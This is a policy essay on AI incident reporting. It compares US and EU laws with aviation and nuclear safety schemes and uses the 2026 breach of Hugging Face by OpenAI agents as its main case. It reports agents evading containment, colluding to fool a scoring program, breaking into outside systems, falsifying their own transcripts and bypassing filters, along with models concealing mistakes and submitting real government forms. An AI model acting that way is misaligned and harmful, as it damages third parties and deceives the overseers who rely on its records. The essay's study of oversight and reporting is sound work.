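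Most of those reports are news articles, which rarely contain enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same fault. The editors have tried to supply that detail by recording official responses from the companies involved. Only 5.8% of new incidents since then have received one, and a response may be little more than an acknowledgement. Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies often gave no formal response even when they were clearly responsible because they had both built and operated the system.

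The first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving car is one of the few AI failures that outsiders have been able to study in depth. A researcher was able to identify 24 sources of risk in that case because transport investigators had published their findings. Unlike those investigators, the database's editors cannot demand records or question engineers, and a near miss during a company's own testing usually has no victim who could tell a journalist.

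### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act already require developers to report some incidents. New York's RAISE Act will too from January 2027. Lawmakers amended it after its passage to follow California's law more closely. The EU's act sets a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines.

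| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large developers of such models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
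| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (law enforcement or another public safety body for the 24-hour reports) | The state, which is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

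The penalties differ greatly in size. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million.

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision.
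- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Only the last kind can occur without harming anyone. An aviation law written this way would cover accidents and leave out most near misses. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

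The EU also defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code allows developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure.

None of the three laws bars the authorities from using a report against the company that filed it, and a late report also gives them evidence that the company missed the deadline. California exempts reports from its public records law, and EU officials must protect trade secrets, but these protections mainly keep information from the public and competitors. The FAA, by contrast, may not use a pilot's ASRS report in an enforcement case against that pilot.

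### Employees who speak up

Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper revealed the practice in Vox that May, and OpenAI said it would release former staff from those agreements.

SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns with the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel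 and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The RAISE Act has no employee protections of its own, but New York's general labour law protects workers who report violations or dangers to public safety. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

These rules protect someone who reports a danger or a violation. They don't protect an engineer from discipline for causing the problem, whereas the EU's aviation law on incident reporting gives that protection for honest mistakes. An engineer who misconfigured a test environment and reported it would depend on the employer's promise of a blameless post-mortem, much as an American reactor operator does.

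### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The tests took place in closed environments, with some of OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates below.

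| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for others in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The shared service fails. Responders find that agents have taken control of it, and rebuild it. Hacking tests resume |
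| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

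OpenAI took about a week to notice the intrusion, then disclosed it quickly. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Three days later it found credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the breach. OpenAI (2026) announced the intrusion the next day.

The delay came earlier, in getting word of the message board to leadership. Staff had seen the board in late May, and the people who handled the 27 June alert had also identified it. But when the shared service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Warnings had similarly stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC before the Three Mile Island accident.

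The decision of 27 June may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. A hacking test is meant to produce activity that security tools flag, so the staff on call had some reason to treat the alert as normal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several signals and failing to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

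### Two investigations of the same breach

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. It is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's technical report (Fortune, 2026).

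| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period examined | April to July, including earlier training | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Why agents misbehaved | They cheated on tests, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals | Many had impossible tasks and worked together to fool the program that scored them |
| Why they attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to find solutions | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
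| Failures in the organisation | Monitoring did not cover these tests, and staff did not pass on early warnings effectively | Outside the agreed scope |

The two accounts agree on most points. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which may have taught them to do it again. The unsolved tasks and the rewards in training resemble Reason's latent conditions, since both were in place before anyone ran the July tests.

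Many agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject those answers because of how the agents had obtained them. This supports METR's explanation that the agents attacked to understand or deceive the scoring program, rather than to get answers. A company that thinks its agents were looking for answers will hide the answers, which may not prevent this kind of attack.

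Agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, a problem investigators don't have with a flight recorder. This occurred in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined, though only on a small scale. There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's work and could remove any non-public information from its report. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI also went beyond the narrow terms it had set by inviting the researchers back twice and giving them more data when they pointed out gaps.

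METR's scope did not include how OpenAI had handled the warnings, OpenAI's own investigation, or its planned repairs. Nobody independent has therefore published an account of why the team that saw the message board in May did not convey its significance, or what the staff on call knew in June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing those matters. Like a blameless post-mortem, its reports name none of the employees involved, but they do not explain why each decision made sense to the people making it, as a blameless post-mortem would.

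Six months before the breach, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) described how outside assessors get access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and how developers can strongly influence the scope, timing and publication of the results. After the breach, METR called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search training data and interview staff.

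### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies rank higher on the scale of remedy strength than the training sessions that hospitals favour. It removed the shared service from the test environment, shut down the model most responsible for the attack and locked away its weights. It now requires dangerous or untrusted code to run behind two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI also extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to more tests and training runs. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

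On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. A new rule addresses this by requiring staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

OpenAI announced many of these changes before finishing them, and it published no deadlines or independent checks for most of them. An early test came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models. Containment had failed again, but OpenAI responded much faster than in May and June.

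### A breach that the law did not cover

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, although the law had been in force for more than six months. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The breach killed and injured nobody. The law's fourth category of incident comes closest, because some agents tried to disguise what they were doing, but it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act would also have been hard to apply, because it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that drove the attack was for internal use only.

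OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Regulators would see what developers found only if the amendment also required them to report it.

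On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

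### Two slower disclosures

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In a separate case in June, OpenAI's models gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government in September.

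| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | The government in September |

Both of the later disclosures came about three months after the first events. Such a delay can occur because a company is slow to detect an incident, which better monitoring can fix, or slow to admit it, which may take a legal deadline to fix. The timing of Anthropic's announcement suggests that OpenAI's prompted it to check its past tests, or at least to publish what it had found. If so, one company's disclosure helped uncover another's incidents, which is what the designers of shared reporting systems hope for.

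The Medicare case is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. It had told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it made the connection. In that case, though, Hugging Face had already announced its breach and was investigating, so OpenAI's part would probably have come out anyway. Data breach laws may not help either, since they usually require whoever held the data to notify people, not the owner of the agent that broke in.

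### Government investigations and candour

State and federal officials began asking for evidence soon after these disclosures. The week OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company about the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials, and planned to make senior executives testify.

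Also on 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That suit concerns consumers rather than escaped agents, but the company's lawyers have to consider all of these cases when deciding what it can safely publish.

The week before, a White House task force had announced that AI companies must notify the government of incidents immediately and fix the problems. It was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Andrew Ferguson, who co-chairs the task force, also chairs the FTC, which is investigating the companies that would file these reports. Pilots faced a similar arrangement in 1975, when the FAA asked them to report their own violations to it.

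Investigators can obtain internal post-mortems, so engineers may start to write less in them. Companies may also route inquiries through lawyers. OpenAI retained the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside counsel. This arrangement can help an American company keep experts' findings out of court, but it doesn't always work. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

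METR's experience is more direct evidence that candour is fragile. Its researchers write that they knew a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but they felt this pressure even though they were independent and had no power to punish anyone. The FTC also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If these include evaluators such as METR, developers will have to assume that anything they show an evaluator could reach the agency.

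There is little sign so far that the investigations have silenced the companies. OpenAI published its technical report within days of Alabama's subpoena, and the report included the alert that its staff had not acted on. The Indian Express article *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI's July announcement, so the announcement did not set off the federal investigation. The threat of enforcement can also encourage candour, because a company that is caught hiding an incident may also be charged with deceiving the public.

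That incentive influences executives deciding what to publish about an incident they already know about. It has much less effect on an engineer deciding whether to mention a strange message in a log, because the engineer gains nothing from the company's reputation for openness and may worry about causing trouble for colleagues.

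## Which conditions carry over to AI developers

An engineer who finds a strange message in a log may keep quiet for much the same reasons as a pilot in 1975. The arrangements that persuaded pilots to report depended on features of aviation, only some of which apply to frontier AI developers.

| Condition | US aviation | US nuclear power | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty that someone can waive | The FAA can forgo a fine or suspension | The NRC mostly penalises companies | Engineers need no licence, so the main threat is the employer |
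| A crowd large enough for anonymity | Tens of thousands of flights a day | Fewer than 100 plants | A handful of companies with small teams |
| A neutral recipient | NASA | None for a worker's own errors | None with official backing |
| An independent investigator | NTSB | Usually the company or the regulator | Only at the company's invitation |
| A shared vocabulary | Treaty definitions | The NRC's list of reportable events | Competing definitions |
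| Frequent, survivable incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Power to order a repair | FAA | NRC | Limited, with bills before Congress |

### What an engineer stands to lose

The fines in the California, New York and EU laws apply to companies, while an engineer who reports a problem risks losing a job, a promotion or colleagues' goodwill. A regulator has no power to impose those personal penalties, so it cannot waive them. The EU's aviation rule, which stops employers from penalising staff for what they report, is therefore a better model than the FAA's waiver.

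A proposed US defence programme for reporting AI incidents shows that a promise of leniency can offer little protection. According to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, under the draft someone who reports in good faith is protected only from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Officials could still act if they found other evidence. The promise also covers only contracts, so it would do little to protect a contractor's employee from dismissal. ASAP also lets airlines act on independent evidence, but a union representative sits on its committee. Most AI engineers have no union, so they would have to elect a representative.

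### Who would read the reports

In October 2026, the White House's AI task force assigned Emil Michael to work out how developers will report breaches and other incidents to the federal government, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Michael oversees research and engineering at the US Department of War, which buys AI systems, and the task force's co-chair runs the agency that is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the department nor the agency is in the position of NASA, which wants the data but has no power over the people who supply it.

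The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and cannot fine developers, comes closer to the role of aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have NIST support voluntary reporting of flaws in AI systems. A flaw in a model is different from an engineer's mistake in running it, so NIST would probably need a wider remit to do what ASRS does.

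OpenAI has set up its own channel for reporting unexpected model behaviour. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that any employee may flag a case in which a model departed from its goals, instructions or safety limits. The company's safety and alignment teams investigate the case and assess whether to publish it. They aim to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more work within 12, but complex cases have no fixed timetable. The first six reports included cases of models concealing mistakes and agents sharing files without permission. The channel resembles a nuclear plant's corrective action programme, in which the operator ranks its own faults. Outsiders may wait longest for the complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones.

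### Small teams and unfamiliar hazards

If someone reported that agents were leaving messages for one another in a shared service, colleagues would know which team had been running those tests. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, suggests leaving narrative out of standard reports and using categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. But a scheme that received 200 reports a year and required at least ten in each category could have no more than 20 categories, and the agents' messages might be recorded only as "loss of containment". The NRC's event reports in the early 1980s had a similar weakness, as most contained too little detail to show why anyone had made an error.

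The categories of AI incident are unsettled. Aviation can count altitude deviations because everyone agrees on what counts as one. AI incident databases use different definitions, and *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that the field also lacks standard formats, assessment procedures and incentives to disclose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that models may show new capabilities after release and cause kinds of incident that nobody anticipated, so a fixed list of categories would soon be out of date. ASRS keeps the reporter's own words alongside its codes, which lets analysts search old reports for a hazard that was named only recently. In a small industry, those words could reveal who the reporter is, so AI developers would have to choose between keeping them searchable and better concealing the reporter's identity.

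People who report incidents can stay anonymous more easily among the many businesses that use AI agents. Matias and Zhang write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. They also describe a University of Toronto demonstration of a computer worm that ran on publicly available models and changed its strategy as it spread. A reporting scheme limited to frontier developers would receive no reports from the people who first noticed such a worm.

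AI developers have many survivable incidents. During a test, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer writes that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and that the department processed none of them. However, airlines learned little from near misses that looked harmless, and AI developers may also learn little from incidents like this one, which looks more harmless than most.

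### Investigators and repairs

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach but that EU rules did not require an independent investigation. Two bills in Congress would create a federal investigator for major cyber incidents, including those involving AI.

| | ROOT CAUSE Act | Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act |
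|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres | Senator Edward Markey |
| Where the board sits | Inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Independent |
| Role | Finds root causes and recommends measures, but assigns no liability | Finds causes and publishes its findings; can subpoena evidence |
| Near misses | Focus is on significant incidents | Voluntary, anonymised reporting system |

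Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes the first bill, and ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes the second. Markey's bill is closer to the NTSB model, since Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s to make it independent. A board inside CISA would be poorly suited to investigate a failure by CISA. Under either bill, the board might not have the authority to investigate a model that deceived its testers without breaking into anything.

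Someone must also have the authority to require repairs. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn from the market, but that power is of little use when a company keeps a model for internal use. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face breach began. CFO Dive reports that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk".

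These are emergency powers, but most repairs in aviation and nuclear power are small, such as adding a step to a test procedure. A better model for such repairs is the NRC's rule that companies must find and correct faults, with inspectors checking that they do. States might not be free to adopt a similar rule, because the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on incident reporting. According to a November 2026 summary from one of its sponsors, the Act would instead preserve more protective state laws.

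### Where nuclear power is the closer model

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, small teams and legal duties that fall mainly on the company. One company's accident could also turn the public against all of them. In nuclear power, fear of this gave INPO, the industry's own inspectorate, much of its influence.

But the utilities that founded INPO mostly served separate territories, while frontier developers compete for the same customers. A frank account of how an agent escaped could reveal how a company trains its models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that concern about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. Nuclear utilities also have a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership. AI developers have no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests about which AI risks they may exclude.

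Neither aviation nor nuclear power offers much guidance on what to publish. A bulletin about a slippery runway helps pilots and harms nobody, but a bulletin about a flaw in an AI company's containment could help an attacker who reads it before the company fixes the flaw. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a shorter version. Another developer who reads only the shorter version might learn that a danger exists but not learn enough to find it in its own systems.

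AI systems also change faster than aircraft. Canada took six years to publish its final response to the Dryden inquiry, and airlines were still flying similar aircraft by then. Brundage and colleagues write that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Findings about who can stop a test or who receives an alert should last longer than findings about a particular model, so they deserve priority.

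Developers might also be unable to learn from a first serious AI accident. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sufficiently large failure might be impossible to recover from or too obscure to reconstruct. That possibility makes near misses more valuable, but it also means that nobody could check whether the near misses being reported were the ones that led to disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues against focusing on hypothetical catastrophes because this draws attention away from risks in existing systems, but near-miss reporting is useful on either view.

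### How a warning becomes normal

A reporting scheme depends on people noticing that something is wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster showed how they can stop noticing. The space shuttle broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had found erosion in the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without bad intentions, because everyone may sincerely believe that the risk is small.

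Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier developers are exposed to the four mechanisms behind it:

- **Production pressure:** competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like delay.
- **False assurance from success:** people take each release without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of work keeps warnings from those who could act on them.
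- **Weak independent oversight:** developers define, run and enforce many of the tests meant to restrain them.

Barkett and colleagues concede that the evidence doesn't prove such drift is happening. Safety researchers have left AI developers, complaining that products came first, and companies have revised their safety policies, but organisations learning under difficult conditions might look the same from outside. The researchers propose, but do not carry out, a test of whether policy revisions follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or a competitor's move, which would suggest drift.

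The alert of 27 June 2026 partly fits the pattern, since OpenAI's staff took it as normal for a hacking test, but one decision isn't enough to show a drift. OpenAI's later rule on pausing tests after severe alerts puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue. Barkett and colleagues recommend the same principle for releases, where each stage would require new evidence of safety.

Just culture can miss this kind of drift. If everyone at a company skips a check, a peer applying the substitution test will say they would have skipped it too. That is probably fair to the engineer who skipped it, but somebody outside the team still has to ask why the check lapsed.

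### When the AI system is one of the actors

At Hugging Face, AI agents carried out the break-in themselves, and some of the methods that investigators use with pilots don't work on them.

AI developers can keep better records than airlines can. A developer can store every command an agent issues and rerun the same model in a copy of the environment, changing one fact at a time. Moshansky could not rerun the Dryden takeoff decision with a working auxiliary power unit. Investigators would need many runs, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The developer would have to keep the model and store the logs where agents cannot alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts.

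A model's account of why it acted is weaker evidence than a pilot's, because the explanation it generates may not describe what caused the act. A pilot's memory is fallible too, but immunity gives a pilot a reason to be honest, and investigators can't offer a model anything comparable. Careless retraining might make the problem worse. If a developer penalises a model for openly describing a forbidden act, the model may learn to commit the act without describing it.

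The substitution test has no obvious meaning here either. A copy of the same model has the same faults, so it isn't an independent peer, and a different model's restraint would not make the first one negligent. Comparing models can still help investigators find causes. If several different models attack a scoring program under the same conditions, the conditions are probably the cause. If only one does, investigators should look harder at its training.

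Franchina, writing about AI and just culture in aviation, calls for a change of thinking in which humans and machines share responsibility. The danger is that nobody can discipline a machine or collect damages from it, so any share assigned to the machine may simply reduce the company's. Reason's and Marx's questions still apply to the human decisions, which in the Hugging Face case included:

- setting agents tasks that no model had ever solved;
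- using training that sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions;
- switching off safeguards and leaving these tests unmonitored;
- letting the test continue after the June alert;
- deciding whom to tell about the message board.

An engineer may have made one of these decisions under a timetable that an executive set. An inquiry that examined only the engineer's actions would repeat the mistake of examining only the captain's.

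### Proposals and objections

Barkett and colleagues want an AI version of ASRS that is "anonymous, no-fault". That is looser than the original, which is confidential rather than anonymous and whose protections do not cover crimes. If reports were fully anonymous, no one could telephone the reporter, and those calls matter more when a hazard is unfamiliar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also cites ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting.

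*Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the EU's aviation regulation as proof that reporting can be mandatory and reporters still treated leniently, and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act. According to Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, the legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis would separate incident reports from liability and have independent bodies investigate. Annex 13 makes much the same separation for aircraft accidents.

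Aviation's protections cover individual staff, while the AI Act puts the duty to report on companies. Shielding companies from liability for what they report could therefore leave their engineers as exposed as before. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI received fuller responses than individual users did. If that pattern is general, individual users would lose the most from giving companies immunity.

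A better rule would protect the engineer's report but still hold the company accountable using other evidence, such as its logs. The company's lawyers may then tell staff to write less, so the rule would also need to strongly protect anyone who reports outside the company. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose legal protection for outside researchers who test and audit in good faith, designed to avoid creating a gap in liability.

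Another objection is that a company cannot create a culture simply by adopting practices. Kroll and colleagues argue that no isolated practice makes AI safe, and they list symbolic compliance among the hazards. They want senior safety posts and rewards for people who persistently look for faults. Experience in other industries gives their warning some support. American nuclear plants that copied the NRC's standard arrangements often ignored the safety groups they had created, and a decade of just culture programmes barely changed what hospital staff said about blame. James Reason was more hopeful that practices could create a culture. ASRS gives his view some support, though pilots' organisations also backed it.

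### One possible design

The table sets out one scheme designed to meet these objections. "Evidence" means that someone has observed the effect in another industry, and "analogy" means only that another industry does something similar. Nobody has tested any of these choices at an AI developer.

| Question | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who files? | Anyone who works on or tests a model, including contractors, and businesses that use agents | Analogy: anyone on site can report a fault at a nuclear plant |
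| With whom? | A body that cannot punish, such as NIST, whose analysts can telephone the reporter | Evidence: reports rose about tenfold when NASA replaced the FAA |
| What protects the reporter? | A ban on discipline or legal penalties for honest errors | Partial evidence: Danish reports rose after the 2001 law, which also changed other things |
| What protects the company? | No immunity, but lighter treatment of minor faults that it corrects | Analogy: the NRC's noncited violations |
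| What is excluded? | Sabotage, tampering with logs and conscious disregard of a serious danger | Analogy: aviation's exclusions, which rest on Reason's argument about fairness |
| Who investigates serious harm? | An independent board with subpoena power | Analogy: the NTSB |
| Who must act? | A named executive answers by a deadline, and a regulator can order the repair and check it | Evidence that warnings stall without such a duty, but only analogy for the remedy |

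Suppose the scheme had existed in late May 2026, and an engineer noticed agents using a shared service as a message board. She had left the service open to them by mistake, and she includes that error in her report. An analyst calls her, removes her name from the report and checks for similar reports from other developers. The analyst then warns all the developers that agents may communicate through shared services, without saying where it happened. The executive responsible for her company's tests has to reply. Her employer is not allowed to discipline her for leaving the service open, but it could if she had deleted the messages to hide her mistake.

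The AI industry is small enough that colleagues would probably guess who had reported a problem. A ban on disciplining people for reporting therefore has to work even when everyone knows who they are. It would be hard to enforce if an employer retaliated with a poor appraisal a year later.

Timing would be a problem too. If the executive had 30 days to reply, the deadline would have passed about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An urgent report would need an answer within days, and the analyst would have had to recognise its urgency from one engineer's account of some odd messages.
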